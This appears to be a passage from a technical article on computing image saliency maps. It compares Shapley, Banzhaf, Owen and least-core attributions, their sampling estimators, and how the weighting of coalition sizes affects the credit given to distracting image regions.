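Regression has an advantage over the difference of means because a sample is never perfectly balanced. In 980 masks, a patch of sky may by chance appear slightly more often with the dog's head than without it. The difference of means then attributes some of the head's effect to the sky, while regression estimates both effects together. If a linear model explains three quarters of the variance in the scores, the standard error of 0.013 in the earlier example falls to about 0.006. The difference of means would need four times as many masks to reach the same standard error.

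Pairing each mask with its opposite removes more noise. The fit depends only on the difference between the two scores in each pair, so a constant added to every score cancels. Effects that involve two regions cancel too, because the product of their codes stays the same when both signs flip.

*Kernel Banzhaf* also proves an error bound that depends on γ, the squared error of the best linear fit divided by the squared size of its predictions. The median γ was around 100 in the tests on small data sets, which makes the bound weak. But the model in step 4 has no constant, so γ includes the average score as error. In the dog picture, subtracting the average score of 0.45 lowers γ from 2.9 to 0.11. The pairs cancel the average anyway, so the method is better than its bound suggests.

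Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, estimates Shapley values:

1. Score the fully hidden image and the full image.
2. For each further mask, draw the number of visible cells s, with probability proportional to 1 / [s(49 − s)], then choose s cells at random.
3. Fit a linear model that matches the two scores from step 1 exactly and the others as closely as possible.

Step 3 weights all masks equally because step 2 already draws them in proportion to the Shapley kernel. This favours masks that show or hide very few cells, and about 23% of the draws show just one cell or hide just one. Kernel SHAP uses 978 masks plus the two end images, the same total as Kernel Banzhaf.

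### Why masks at p = 0.5 suit Shapley values badly

Scores already computed for RISE masks can, in principle, be reused to estimate Shapley values. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* describes the required reweighting, which divides each score's Shapley weight by the probability of drawing that mask.

In practice, masks drawn at p = 0.5 are poorly suited to estimating Shapley values because the number of visible cells varies too little. It averages 24.5 with a standard deviation of 3.5, and only about one mask in 700 shows fewer than 14 or more than 35 cells. The Shapley value gives equal weight to all 49 sizes of coalition that a region can join, from 0 to 48 cells. Masks with 14 to 35 visible cells cover only 21 of these sizes, or 43% of the weight.

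The rare masks need very large weights to make up for this. The table gives the factor that multiplies a mask's score for each visible region before averaging.

| Visible cells | How often such a mask occurs | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1 in 9 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 1 in 68,500 | 6,850 |
| 1 | 1 in 11 trillion | 11 trillion |

A run of 4,000 masks will almost certainly contain none with only one visible cell. The resulting saliency map may look stable, but it leaves out more than half of the Shapley value's weight. If a mask with ten visible cells appears, it has as much weight as 19,000 ordinary masks and can change the whole map.

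Reweighting from one keep probability to another has the same problem in a milder form. If masks drawn at 0.5 serve to estimate weighted Banzhaf values at q, their unequal weights reduce the effective number of masks to about

N / [1 + 4(q − 0.5)²]^49

With 4,000 masks, this leaves about 2,460 for q = 0.45 and 590 for q = 0.4, but fewer than three for q = 0.3. Reusing masks is therefore reasonable for a small change in keep probability, but a large change requires new ones.

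### Drawing the size first

The remedy is to draw the number of visible cells first, with every size from 1 to 48 equally likely, and then choose that many cells at random. After scoring N such masks and the two end images, the user computes

Shapley value of i ≈ [v(all) − v(none)] / 49 + (48 / N) × Σ v(S_k) × c_k(i)

where c_k(i) is 1/s if mask k shows region i and −1/(49 − s) if it hides it, and s is the number of cells the mask shows. The factor on a score, 48 times c_k(i), now has a size between 1 and 48 instead of ranging into the trillions. The factors for one mask also sum to zero over all regions, so the estimates always add up to v(all) − v(none), even in a small sample.

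Leverage SHAP, a refinement of Kernel SHAP, samples every mask size with equal probability, while Kernel SHAP samples very small and very large masks more often. For Shapley values, the general sampling rule in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators* falls between the two, choosing a mask size of s out of n regions with probability proportional to 1 / √(s(n − s)).

| How masks are drawn | Show or hide just one cell | Show 21 to 28 cells |
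|---|---|---|
| Each cell independently, p = 0.5 | practically never | 75% |
| Every size equally likely | 4% | 17% |
| Probability proportional to 1 / √(s(n − s)) | 11% | 12% |
| Kernel SHAP | 23% | 7% |

### Correcting a fitted model

A linear fit to a sample gives a biased estimate and misses the nonlinear part of the scores. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators* corrects this by combining regression with reweighting. The method fits any model f whose Shapley or Banzhaf values are easy to compute, takes those values as a first estimate, and then adds a reweighted average of the remaining errors, v(S) − f(S). The noise in the result depends on how badly f fits rather than on how large the scores are.

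The method splits the masks into ten parts and corrects f on each part after training it on the other nine. This makes the estimate unbiased. If f were trained on the same masks used to correct it, its errors would look too small. Linear MSR uses a linear model for f, while Tree MSR uses an ensemble of decision trees, which can represent combinations of regions.

Liu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint*, show that all the estimators that score masks independently have a main error term of the same form. With m masks, the mean squared error is approximately

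Var[ weight of S × (v(S) − h(S)) ] / m

where h is the model that the method uses, openly or implicitly. For Kernel SHAP, h is the best linear fit. For the simplest reweighting, h is zero, and so the whole score counts as noise. A user can therefore reduce the error either by finding a better h or by drawing more masks where the weighted errors are large.

Their method, EASE, does both. It uses 20% of the budget on a pilot sample to learn which mask sizes have the largest weighted errors, then draws the remaining masks accordingly. It fits h to minimise the formula above instead of the plain prediction error.

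### Accuracy at equal budgets

The tests use the relative squared error, which is the sum of squared errors over all regions divided by the sum of squared true values. A value of 0.05 means the error vector is about 22% as long as the true attribution vector, and 0.001 means about 3%.

| Target | Estimator | Passes per feature | Relative squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banzhaf | Direct procedure | 20 | 0.002 to 0.017 |
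| Banzhaf | Maximum sample reuse | 20 | 0.037 to 0.055 |
| Banzhaf | Kernel Banzhaf | 20 | below 0.0001 to 0.0012 |
| Shapley | Permutation sampling | 40 | 0.00148 |
| Shapley | Kernel SHAP | 40 | 0.00088 |
| Shapley | Linear MSR | 40 | 0.00054 |
| Shapley | Leverage SHAP | 40 | 0.00046 |
| Shapley | Tree MSR | 40 | 0.00014 |

The Banzhaf rows come from *Kernel Banzhaf* and give the range of median errors over eight data sets. The Shapley rows come from *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators* and give the mean error over eight data sets. All of these data sets are tables, such as census records and medical measurements, and none contains images. Those in the Banzhaf tests have 8 to 241 features.

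Maximum sample reuse did worse than the direct procedure on all eight Banzhaf data sets. This fits the variance comparison above if the features' marginal contributions were fairly constant. Maximum sample reuse could do better than the direct procedure on an image whose regions depend strongly on one another.

*Kernel Banzhaf* also added random noise to the scores, similar to the noise that arises when an image generator fills the hidden regions differently each time. Kernel Banzhaf was the most accurate method at low noise, but maximum sample reuse caught up with it as the noise increased. The direct procedure was the least accurate at every noise level, probably because each difference contains the noise of two scores.

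Tree MSR has the lowest error in the table, but it does worse than Kernel SHAP when there are too few masks to train its trees well. The test may also have favoured it on the larger data sets, where the models to be explained were made of decision trees. That cannot fully explain its low error, since on the Adult census data, where the model was a neural network, its error was about 30 times lower than that of Leverage SHAP.

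Of these three comparisons, only the one by Liu and colleagues includes images. They cut photographs from CIFAR-10 into a four-by-four grid, filled hidden patches with grey, and used a vision transformer's logit for the predicted class as the score. With 16 patches, there are only 65,536 coalitions, so they could compute the exact Shapley values. On 30 photographs, EASE had the lowest error for most budgets up to 3,200 passes per image, and its lead was clearer than on the three tabular datasets. But on artificial games, it did not always beat the best specialised estimators of weighted Banzhaf values.

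For a grid of 49 cells, these results favour a regression method over a difference of means, but they don't show how large the advantage would be. A linear model may fit the logit for a small photograph much better than the saturated probability for a large one. A user can check this with little computation by fitting the model to some of the masks and measuring how much of the variance it explains in the rest.

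### Training a network to produce the map

All the procedures so far start from scratch for every image. A *trained explainer* is a second neural network that takes an image and returns an attribution for every patch in one forward pass. *SALVAGE* (Naouar, Raum and colleagues, 2025) describes how this approach developed from FastSHAP to ViT Shapley, which uses a vision transformer as the explainer.

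Training repeats the Kernel SHAP regression across many images, without first computing their Shapley values. For each image, the program draws masks according to Shapley weights, runs the classifier on the masked images, and adjusts the explainer so that its attributions for the visible patches add up to the classifier's score.

The explainer saves computation only after it has been trained. For most of their data sets, Naouar and colleagues made 50 passes through the training images, using 32 masks per image in each pass, or 1,600 masks per image in total. This is worthwhile for explaining a large archive of similar images, but not for checking a few photographs. The researchers also trained the classifier on masked images for 50 rounds before explaining it. This makes its scores for masked images more sensible, but the resulting map describes the retrained classifier rather than the original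 one.

Salvage changes ViT Shapley in two ways. First, the explainer gives each patch two numbers, one for when the patch is visible and one for when it is hidden, adds up the number that applies to each patch, and converts the sum into class probabilities. Second, the explainer learns to match these probabilities to the classifier's. The attribution of a patch is the difference between its two numbers. This difference is on the logit scale, so it does not estimate the Shapley value of the probability.

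Salvage also chooses its masks differently, because random masks often hide too little or too much, which makes nearly all the scores high or nearly all of them low. It first draws the number of patches uniformly at random, then picks patches according to their current attributions. If three patches have attributions of 0, 1 and 3, their chances of being picked first are 0, 25% and 75%. Half of the masks show the picked patches and half hide them. Unless the training corrects for this, coalitions of the same size no longer count equally, so the target is no longer exactly a semivalue.

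Naouar and colleagues compared the methods by the area between the two removal curves, the measure Blücher and colleagues used for fills. The table gives this area multiplied by 100 (higher is better).

| Images | RISE | ViT Shapley | Salvage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pet breeds | 63.7 | 61.1 | 68.5 |
| ImageNette (ten ImageNet classes) | 22.9 | 40.3 | 51.3 |
| X-rays (MURA) | 56.5 | 65.3 | 68.6 |
| White blood cells | 20.7 | 57.4 | 69.7 |

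Salvage did best on all four sets, and RISE did better than ViT Shapley on one. These numbers measure only how well each method ranks the patches, not how close it comes to the exact Shapley values, which are infeasible to compute for the 196 patches of a typical image.

Exact Shapley values plus the score of the empty image add up to the classifier's score for every class, which gives a simple test of an explainer's totals. Naouar and colleagues classified ImageNette images by adding up each explainer's outputs. Salvage's totals gave the right class for 98.9% of the images, compared with 99.7% for the classifier, while ViT Shapley's were almost never right. Guessing would be right about 10% of the time, so ViT Shapley's totals seem to have had a systematic offset rather than random errors.

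### Dividing the image step by step

Another way to save passes is to treat large areas as single players and divide only those that matter. This relies on the *Owen value*, which Guillermo Owen introduced in 1977 for games whose players belong to groups. The groups form a tree in which the whole image splits into two parts, each part splits into two more, and so on.

In a tree of this kind, each region's value is an average of its marginal contributions to a restricted set of coalitions. In these coalitions, the other part at every split above the region is either entirely visible or entirely hidden, with equal weight on both. A region six splits down therefore has 2^6 = 64 marginal contributions. A balanced tree over 49 cells needs at most 49 × 64 = 3,136 marginal contributions, many of which share scores.

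In the dog picture, suppose the first split separates the dog from the grass and the second separates the head from the body. The Owen values are then 0.45 for the head, 0.25 for the body and 0.10 for the grass. They add up to 0.80, as the Shapley values do, but the grass gets less than its Shapley value of 0.133. If the first split instead separates the head from everything else, the head gets 0.40. The Owen values therefore depend on the tree, even with unlimited computing time.

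SHAP's Partition Explainer, a widely used program for images, always cuts a rectangle in half across its longer side. *ShapBPT*, by Rashid, Amparore and colleagues, builds the tree from the image instead. It starts with single pixels and repeatedly merges two neighbouring areas, giving priority to pairs whose union has a narrow range of colours, a small area and a short outline. The resulting splits tend to follow the edges of objects, so a few of them may be enough to separate a dog from a lawn.

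Both programs work from the top down, repeatedly splitting the area with the largest total attribution until they have used their allotted passes. Each split takes two passes. This concentrates the work on important areas, but it can miss some. If one half of an area raises the score by 0.3 and the other lowers it by 0.3, the total is zero, so the programs won't split that area while another has a larger total.

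Rashid and colleagues tested budgets of 100, 500 and 1,000 passes on classifiers, an object detector and an anomaly detector. They measured deletion and insertion scores and the overlap between the map and the object's outline. Over all the experiments, the image-based tree did better than the rectangular one, and even with 100 passes it outperformed most of the other methods. A tree that follows outlines has an advantage on overlap, whether or not its values are accurate.

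They also asked 20 people to rank four maps for each of four photographs by how well each map helped them understand the prediction. The image-based tree came first in 51% of the cases, Grad-CAM (a gradient-based method) in 33%, LIME in 10%, and the Partition Explainer in 6%. The rankings measure how helpful people found the maps, which may depend on how clean the outlines look.

### Adding several regions per step

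The Multi-Feature Baseline Shapley method shortens permutation sampling by revealing several regions at each step. With seven cells per step, one random order takes seven steps instead of 49.

Dividing the change in the score among the seven cells is difficult. Suppose each gets an equal share, and a single cell is responsible for the entire score of 0.80 while the other 48 do nothing. Over many random orders, the important cell gets 0.80 / 7 = 0.114 instead of 0.80, and each irrelevant cell gets 0.014 instead of zero. The values still add up to 0.80 and the important cell still ranks first, but the map is much flatter and the null-player property no longer holds. More random orders will not fix this, because the equal shares cause it. Keeping cells together in a step makes sense mainly when they have similar effects, as neighbouring cells of a plain lawn might.

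## How the weighting of mask sizes changes the attribution

The same "dog" score can be explained with a RISE map at p = 0.5, with Shapley values, or with *leave-one-out*, which hides one region of the full image at a time. The resulting maps can disagree even when all are computed exactly, because the three methods give different weights to small and large coalitions. Naudot and colleagues describe such weights as an assumption about which coalitions are likely or relevant.

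### One curve for each region

Averaging a region's marginal contributions separately for each number s of other visible regions, as in the earlier table for the dog picture, gives a curve with the heights r(0), r(1), …, r(n − 1). For the grass, the heights are 0.30, 0.20 and −0.10. Every semivalue is a weighted average of such heights:

semivalue of i = Σ ω(s) × r(s), for s = 0 to n − 1

Here ω(s) is the total weight of all coalitions of size s, and the weights sum to 1. For the Shapley value, ω(s) is 1/n at every size. For the weighted Banzhaf value, it is the chance that exactly s of the other regions are visible when each is visible with probability p. Leave-one-out uses only the last point of the curve, and showing a region alone uses only the first.

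*Beta Shapley values* lie between these extremes. They come from drawing a keep probability at random, with a density proportional to

p^(b − 1) × (1 − p)^(a − 1)

and then showing each of the other regions with that probability. The average keep probability is b / (a + b). If a and b are both 1, every p is equally likely and the result is the Shapley value. The pair (4, 1) favours small coalitions, with an average p of 0.2, and the pair (1, 4) favours large ones, with an average of 0.8.

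The table below lists all these rules in order. The second column gives the average number of other visible regions on a seven-by-seven grid, with its standard deviation. The last three columns give the attributions in the three-region dog picture.

| Rule | Other visible regions (of 48) | Head | Body | Grass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region shown alone | 0 | 0.400 | 0.200 | 0.300 |
| Weighted Banzhaf, p = 0.2 | 9.6 ± 2.8 | 0.432 | 0.232 | 0.252 |
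| Beta Shapley (4, 1) | 9.6 ± 8.2 | 0.427 | 0.227 | 0.247 |
| Banzhaf (p = 0.5) | 24 ± 3.5 | 0.450 | 0.250 | 0.150 |
| Shapley | 24 ± 14.1 | 0.433 | 0.233 | 0.133 |
| Beta Shapley (1, 4) | 38.4 ± 8.2 | 0.427 | 0.227 | 0.007 |
| Weighted Banzhaf, p = 0.8 | 38.4 ± 2.8 | 0.432 | 0.232 | 0.012 |
| Leave-one-out | 48 | 0.400 | 0.200 | −0.100 |

The credit for the head and the body barely changes from row to row, because their curves are nearly flat and have the same height at both ends. The curve for the grass falls, so its credit shrinks as the weight moves to larger coalitions.

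Rules with the same average coalition size can still weight particular sizes differently. On the seven-by-seven grid, Beta Shapley (4, 1) gives 7.7% of its weight to the effect of adding the region to an empty image, while the weighted Banzhaf value at p = 0.2 gives it about 0.002%.

*Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains that every semivalue has an average over p like Owen's, with its own probability distribution over p. This applies to rules that work for any number of players and give the same answer when someone adds an irrelevant region to the image. A rule that counted only coalitions of exactly one other region in the dog picture would not qualify, because no keep probability gives that size more than half the weight.

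### The keep probability is a choice of weighting

RISE ranks regions in the same order as the weighted Banzhaf values at its keep probability p, so changing p can change the ranking. At p = 0.2, the grass has a higher value (0.252) than the body (0.232). The two are equal at p = 0.25. The grass's value falls to 0.012 at p = 0.8 and is negative above about p = 0.82.

Sakowicz's advice to keep 20% to 50% of the cells visible was about convergence and locating important regions. In the dog picture, the body ranks above the grass at some settings in that range and below it at others. Two users could therefore follow the advice, draw enough masks to converge, and still report different second-most-important regions.

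On a seven-by-seven grid, each keep probability covers a narrow stretch of the curve. A map made at p = 0.5 mostly measures what a cell adds when 20 to 28 of the other cells are visible, so it gives little information about what the cell adds to a nearly complete photograph. A user can check whether this matters by making centred maps at p = 0.2 and p = 0.8, dividing each by its own 1 − p, and comparing them. If the results agree, the weighting makes little difference for that image. If a region scores much higher at 0.2, it contributes mainly when few other cells are visible.

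For a region with no effect, the variance of the noise in such a corrected map is proportional to 1 / [p(1 − p)]. If the scores vary equally at each p, the same precision therefore takes about 56% more masks at p = 0.2 or 0.8 than at p = 0.5. A low p also makes the map depend more on the fill, because the fill then covers most of the image.

### The least core

Any average can hide harm that occurs in only a few coalitions. The *least core*, which Michael Maschler, Bezalel Peleg and Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1979, imposes a condition on every coalition instead. Let x be a list of attributions that sum to the full image's score, and let the empty image score 0. The *excess* of a coalition S is

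v(S) − (sum of the attributions of the regions in S)

A positive excess means the regions in S score more together than the sum of their attributions. The least core contains the lists of attributions that make the largest excess as small as possible. Game theorists write this minimum as ε*.

In the dog picture, the grass alone scores 0.30, and the head and body together score 0.90. These scores total 1.20, but the attributions of all three regions must total 0.80, which is 0.40 less. Splitting this shortfall equally between the grass and the head-body pair minimizes the largest excess, so ε* is 0.20. The grass then gets 0.10, and the head and body share 0.70.

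The constraints from the other coalitions only limit the head's value to between 0.30 and 0.60, so one least-core solution gives the head 0.60 and the body 0.10, while another gives the head 0.30 and the body 0.40. To get a single map, the user needs a *selector*, a rule for picking one solution.

The *minimum-norm* selector picks the solution with the smallest sum of squares, which gives the head and the body 0.35 each. The *nucleolus* minimises the largest excess, then the second largest, and so on. It gives the head 0.45 and the body 0.25.

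Li and colleagues prove that the minimum-norm solution satisfies efficiency, equal treatment of identical players, and the null-player property, but not linearity. They argue that linearity is itself harmful. They judge a ranking by the total score as one adds players in that order. In an example with four players, the Shapley values rank the players perfectly for each of two games but give the worst possible ranking for the sum of the two games.

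### Why an average can credit a harmful region

In *Seeing Through Distractions*, Nagarajan, Yamauchi and Kera (2026) call a region a *contextual distractor* when adding it to an otherwise complete image lowers the score of the chosen class, even if the predicted label stays the same. The grass in the dog picture is one, because adding it lowers the score from 0.90 to 0.80.

Their main theorem compares the semivalues of a distractor with its attribution in the least core. The coalition of all the other regions can have an excess of at most ε*. Their attributions therefore add up to at least their joint score minus ε*, and the distractor gets what remains. Every least-core solution thus gives the distractor at most its leave-one-out value plus ε*, so that

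semivalue − least-core attribution ≥ semivalue − leave-one-out value − ε*

With the Shapley value, the right-hand side for the grass is 0.133 + 0.10 − 0.20 = 0.033, which equals the grass's Shapley value of 0.133 minus its least-core attribution of 0.10.

Nagarajan and colleagues also assume that the distractor's curve never rises. Under this assumption, a semivalue is never lower than the leave-one-out value, and moving weight to larger coalitions never raises the semivalue relative to the least-core attribution. The theorem guarantees that a semivalue gives the distractor more credit than the least core does if the curve falls far enough, ε* is small enough, and the semivalue puts enough weight on small coalitions. The grass meets the assumption, and its weighted Banzhaf value is above its least-core attribution by 0.152 at p = 0.2 and by 0.05 at p = 0.5, but below it by 0.088 at p = 0.8.

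The inequality also suggests a test that takes less computation, which is to compare each region's Shapley value with its leave-one-out value. A region whose Shapley value is clearly higher helps more on average than it does in the full photograph. Leave-one-out takes only one extra forward pass per region, while the least core requires solving an optimisation problem.

### A red marker on cat photographs

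To test the theorem, Nagarajan and colleagues trained two classifiers, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16, to distinguish dogs, cats and birds. They put a red marker on every dog photograph, 30% of the cat photographs and none of the bird photographs. The marker is therefore strongest evidence for "dog", but it also makes "cat" more likely than "bird". The score was the logit for "cat", and the regions were the 64 cells of an eight-by-eight grid.

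They started from correctly classified cat photographs with a marker. For each one, they drew 2,000 coalitions of the other cells at p = 0.5, scored them with and without the marker, and sorted them by their score without it. They kept 100 photographs per model in which the marker raised the "cat" logit on average in the lowest-scoring fifth of the coalitions and lowered it in the highest-scoring fifth. In the lowest fifth, where little of the cat was recognisable, the marker's average effect was +0.351 for ResNet-50 and +0.917 for the transformer. In the highest fifth, where the other cells already gave strong evidence of a cat, it was −0.373 for ResNet-50 and −1.331 for the transformer.

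The researchers then treated the whole marker as one player and varied the weighting, using 3,200 marginal contributions per photograph for each setting. The table shows how much more credit the marker received under each rule than under the least core.

| Weighting | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| p = 0.2 | 0.457 | 1.742 |
| p = 0.35 | 0.243 | 1.208 |
| p = 0.5 | 0.091 | 0.610 |
| p = 0.65 | −0.030 | 0.132 |
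| p = 0.8 | −0.145 | −0.093 |
| Beta Shapley (4, 1) | 0.479 | 1.331 |
| Shapley | 0.138 | 0.703 |
| Beta Shapley (1, 4) | −0.171 | 0.069 |

The marker's credit fell steadily as larger coalitions gained weight, as the theorem predicts. At p = 0.8, the weighted Banzhaf value gave the marker less credit than the least core did in both models, so raising p does not always bring the two methods closer together.

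In a second comparison, each cell was its own player, and the researchers averaged the attributions of cells at least 40% covered by the marker. This left 74 photographs for ResNet-50 and 80 for the transformer. For ResNet-50, the average was 0.220 with Shapley values, 0.076 with Banzhaf values and 0.041 with the least core. For the transformer, the averages were 0.419, 0.355 and −0.221, in the same order.

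The sweep is strong evidence that the weighting matters, because the model, the photographs and the fill stayed the same. It is weaker evidence about the least core, whose attribution was a constant that the researchers subtracted from every row. That constant was also approximate, because they imposed the least-core condition only on 6,400 random coalitions plus the empty and the full image. The theorem relies on the coalition of everything except the marker, which random draws at p = 0.5 would almost never produce.

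### Fire on a stove and a flag on a pole

Nagarajan and colleagues looked for the same pattern in natural photographs, using Salient ImageNet. This data set marks the image features that an ImageNet classifier responds to, and five people judged whether each feature belongs to the main object. The researchers took features that most judges considered separate from the object, such as the fire on a stove. They located these features again with an object detector and a segmentation program to avoid relying only on the original marks.

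The researchers divided each photograph into 49 regions, filled masked regions with the average colour, and used the logit of the correct class as the score. They kept a region only if, on average, it raised the score of coalitions that scored low without it and lowered the score of coalitions that scored high without it. At least 60% of the coalitions in each group also had to show the expected effect. This left 354 distractors for ResNet-50 and 108 for the transformer. As controls, they used 200 other regions per model that clearly affected the score but did not show this reversal.

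| Model | Regions | Shapley | Least core | Shapley higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Distractors | 2.338 | 1.262 | 82.5% |
| ResNet-50 | Controls | 0.614 | 0.838 | 33.1% |
| ViT-B/16 | Distractors | 2.177 | 1.645 | 80.6% |
| ViT-B/16 | Controls | 1.810 | 1.959 | 40.5% |

For the stove, adding the fire to one coalition lowered the logit from 9.00 to 7.80. The fire's Shapley value was still 3.60, while its least core value was 0.85. In a photograph of a flagpole, adding the American flag to one coalition lowered the logit from 9.87 to 7.05. The flag's Shapley value was 3.76, and its least core value was 1.77.

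Nagarajan and colleagues say that Shapley values overemphasise such cues. But the fire does raise the "stove" score in most coalitions, and a Shapley value is meant to be an average. The fire's value of 3.60 is misleading only if someone takes it to mean that the complete photograph would score lower without the fire. Even the least core gives the fire and the flag positive credit.

The researchers caution that their results describe the selected photographs rather than ImageNet in general. They also chose the distractors and the controls by different criteria, so the comparison does not prove that the reversal causes the difference. They do not recommend putting nearly all the weight on large coalitions, because this could hide a feature's support when little else is visible, just as weighting small coalitions can hide its harm in the full image.

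### What the least core adds and what it costs

The case for the least core is strongest when harmful regions hide one another's effects. *Rethinking Least-Core Computation in Contextual-Distractor Games* (Kera, Yamauchi and Nagarajan, 2026) gives an example with four useful players and two distractors. The useful players contribute 6, 8, 12 and 14, and each distractor contributes 5. The four useful players together also earn a bonus of 60, but only if neither distractor is present. The table gives the Shapley values and three least-core solutions, the first of which is simply the one the optimisation program returned.

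| Player | Shapley | Least core, no selector | Minimum norm | Nucleolus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful, 6 | 7 | 6 | 17.5 | 13.5 |
| Useful, 8 | 9 | 8 | 17.5 | 15.5 |
| Useful, 12 | 13 | 12 | 17.5 | 19.5 |
| Useful, 14 | 15 | 44 | 17.5 | 21.5 |
| Distractor 1 | 3 | 5 | −10 | −10 |
| Distractor 2 | 3 | −25 | −10 | −10 |

Changing p does not help here. A distractor destroys the bonus only when all four useful players are visible and the other distractor is hidden, so its weighted Banzhaf value is

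5 − 60 p⁴ (1 − p)

The minimum, at p = 0.8, is still positive at 0.085. Shapley and Beta Shapley values average this expression over p, so they are positive too. Leave-one-out gives each distractor 5, because the other distractor has already removed the bonus. A user who suspects that the two belong together can merge them into one player, whose weighted Banzhaf value is 10 − 60p⁴, which is negative for any p above 0.64. But the user must know which regions to merge, which the least core doesn't require.

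The same table shows the disadvantage of having many solutions. Without a selector, two identical distractors get 5 and −25. The minimum-norm selector identifies both distractors but gives all four useful players the same credit. Of the three solutions, only the nucleolus both identifies the distractors and keeps the useful players in order. Anyone who publishes a least-core map therefore needs to name the selector.

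Kera and colleagues confirmed this pattern in 60 artificial games with 10 or 14 players. They measured how well each method ranked the harmful players last, on a scale where 1 is perfect. With all coalitions included, the minimum-norm solution scored 1.000 and the Shapley values 0.794. But the Shapley values ordered every pair of useful players correctly, while the minimum-norm solution ordered two thirds of the pairs correctly, with ties counted as errors.

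The advantage depends on having enough coalitions. With a random 10% of coalitions, the minimum-norm solution's score for harmful players fell to 0.879, although it still identified useful players almost perfectly, at 0.983. If a player does harm in only one coalition, a sample that misses that coalition will not show the harm. On a seven-by-seven grid, a sample of 6,400 coalitions includes only about one in 90 billion of those possible.

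Faster optimisation solves only part of this problem. Kera and colleagues propose the *entropic least core*, which replaces the largest excess with a smooth function of all the excesses. It has a single solution, which approaches the nucleolus as the smoothing decreases. Computing it took about five seconds for games with 16 players. A conventional program for the nucleolus finished only half of its runs within an hour, and those took 36 minutes on average. These times exclude scoring all 65,536 coalitions, and 49 regions would produce 563 trillion coalitions.

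Evidence from practical tasks is mixed. *Approximating the Core via Iterative Coalition Sampling* (2024) compared the least core with Shapley values for valuing training examples. On the Boston house price and diabetes data sets, removing the examples ranked highest by the least core harmed the model more than removing those with the highest Shapley values. On chatbot ratings from Chatbot Arena, Shapley values identified the more important examples. Kera and colleagues think the practical advantages of the least core are not fully understood.

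### Which weighting resists errors in the scores

A separate argument concerns how much small errors in the scores can change the map. Lin and colleagues write each rule as a matrix that turns all 2ⁿ coalition scores into n attributions. The *spectral norm* of this matrix is the largest possible ratio of the change in the attributions to the change in the scores, with both changes measured by Euclidean length.

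| Rule | Spectral norm | Value for n = 49 |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | √(n + 1) | 7.07 |
| Shapley value | √(2/n) | 0.20 |
| Mean when included | √((n + 1) / 2ⁿ) | 0.0000003 |
| Banzhaf value | 1 / 2^(n/2 − 1) | 0.00000008 |

Lin and colleagues prove that, of all semivalues, the Banzhaf value has the smallest norm and leave-one-out has the largest. Among attributions that satisfy efficiency and give each region a value between its smallest and largest marginal contributions, the Shapley value has the smallest norm.

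The Banzhaf value does well because it spreads the influence evenly over all coalitions, so an error in any one score has little effect. The Shapley value cannot do this because it satisfies efficiency, which requires the attributions to add up to the difference between the scores of the full and the empty image. An error in either of those two scores therefore changes the sum of the attributions by the same amount.

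The mean score when a region is included has a larger norm than the Banzhaf value because changing every score by the same amount shifts the mean for every region. Centring removes that shift and, at p = 0.5, reduces the norm to half that of the Banzhaf value.

*Data Banzhaf* proves that, among semivalues, the Banzhaf value tolerates the largest total change in the scores before two clearly different players can swap places in the ranking.

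These norms exaggerate the practical difference between the Shapley and Banzhaf values. Suppose that every score on a seven-by-seven grid is off by at most ε. The spectral norm then limits the change in the whole Banzhaf map to a Euclidean length of 2ε, but the limit for the Shapley map is 4.8 million times ε. The Shapley limit is far too pessimistic because it also covers errors of millions of times ε in the few coalitions that the Shapley value weights most heavily, although we assumed that no error exceeds ε.

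Lin and colleagues also derive a limit for the case where no single score is off by more than ε. It is 2√n × ε, or 14ε, for all three rules. Leave-one-out can reach this limit, because one pattern of errors changes every attribution by 2ε. For the Shapley value, bounding the effect of each coalition size separately gives a tighter limit of about 2.8ε. The Shapley value is thus almost as robust as the Banzhaf value against such errors, and leave-one-out is much less robust.

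The bounds also do not account for the size of the attributions, so a rule that shrinks all differences between regions looks more robust than it is. They leave out sampling error too, because the analysis assumes a score for every coalition. Robustness also does not measure relevance, so a Banzhaf map may be very stable and still miss a harm that appears only when most of the image is visible.

Experiments with training examples also favour the Banzhaf value. *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation* (2025) tested whether the ranking of the examples stayed the same when the measure of model performance changed. On almost every data set, the Banzhaf ranking was more stable than the Shapley and Beta Shapley (4, 1) rankings. For data on Titanic passengers, the marginal contributions agreed best across measures at medium coalition sizes, where the Banzhaf value has most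 of its weight. For image regions, the marginal contributions may agree best at other sizes.

### Controlling how much the masks hide

Raising the keep probability p can also keep masked images realistic. *Explaining Similarity in Vision–Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) does this for CLIP, a model that measures how well a caption fits an image. The players are the image's patches and the caption's words or word fragments. Hiding most of them makes the image unrecognisable and the caption ambiguous, so a higher p keeps the inputs closer to those CLIP was trained on.

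FIxLIP explains the similarity as the sum of a constant, one number for each player and one for each pair. It fits these numbers by least squares, weighting each mask by its probability when each player is kept independently with probability p. The number for a pair is its *weighted Banzhaf interaction*, which measures how much the presence of one player changes the contribution of the other.

In the dog picture at p = 0.5, this fit gives the grass 0.35 on its own, −0.20 for its pair with the head and −0.20 for its pair with the body. The head and body are each visible half the time, so the grass's Banzhaf value is 0.35 − 0.10 − 0.10 = 0.15. The separate terms show that the grass supports "dog" on its own but reduces the contributions of the head and body, which can't be seen from the 0.15 alone.

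Independent masking also saves computation. CLIP encodes the image and the caption separately, so a user can encode 1,000 masked images and 1,000 masked captions and then compare all one million pairs. In tests by Baniecki and colleagues, this made running the model more than 20 times faster and the whole procedure about five times faster. They point out that nobody knows whether the weights for Shapley interactions can be split between image and caption in the same way.

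The choice of p had the expected effect when players were removed in order of importance. The explanation fitted at p = 0.7 was more accurate until half the input was missing, and the one fitted at p = 0.3 was more accurate after that.

Another test combined four photographs into one image and measured how well the interactions matched each word to the right photograph. The score was 0.81 at p = 0.3, 0.83 at 0.5 and 0.85 at 0.7, compared with 0.86 for Shapley interactions. Without interactions, Shapley values scored 0.37 and Banzhaf values 0.35, so including pairs affected the score far more than the weighting did.

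### Matching the weighting to the question

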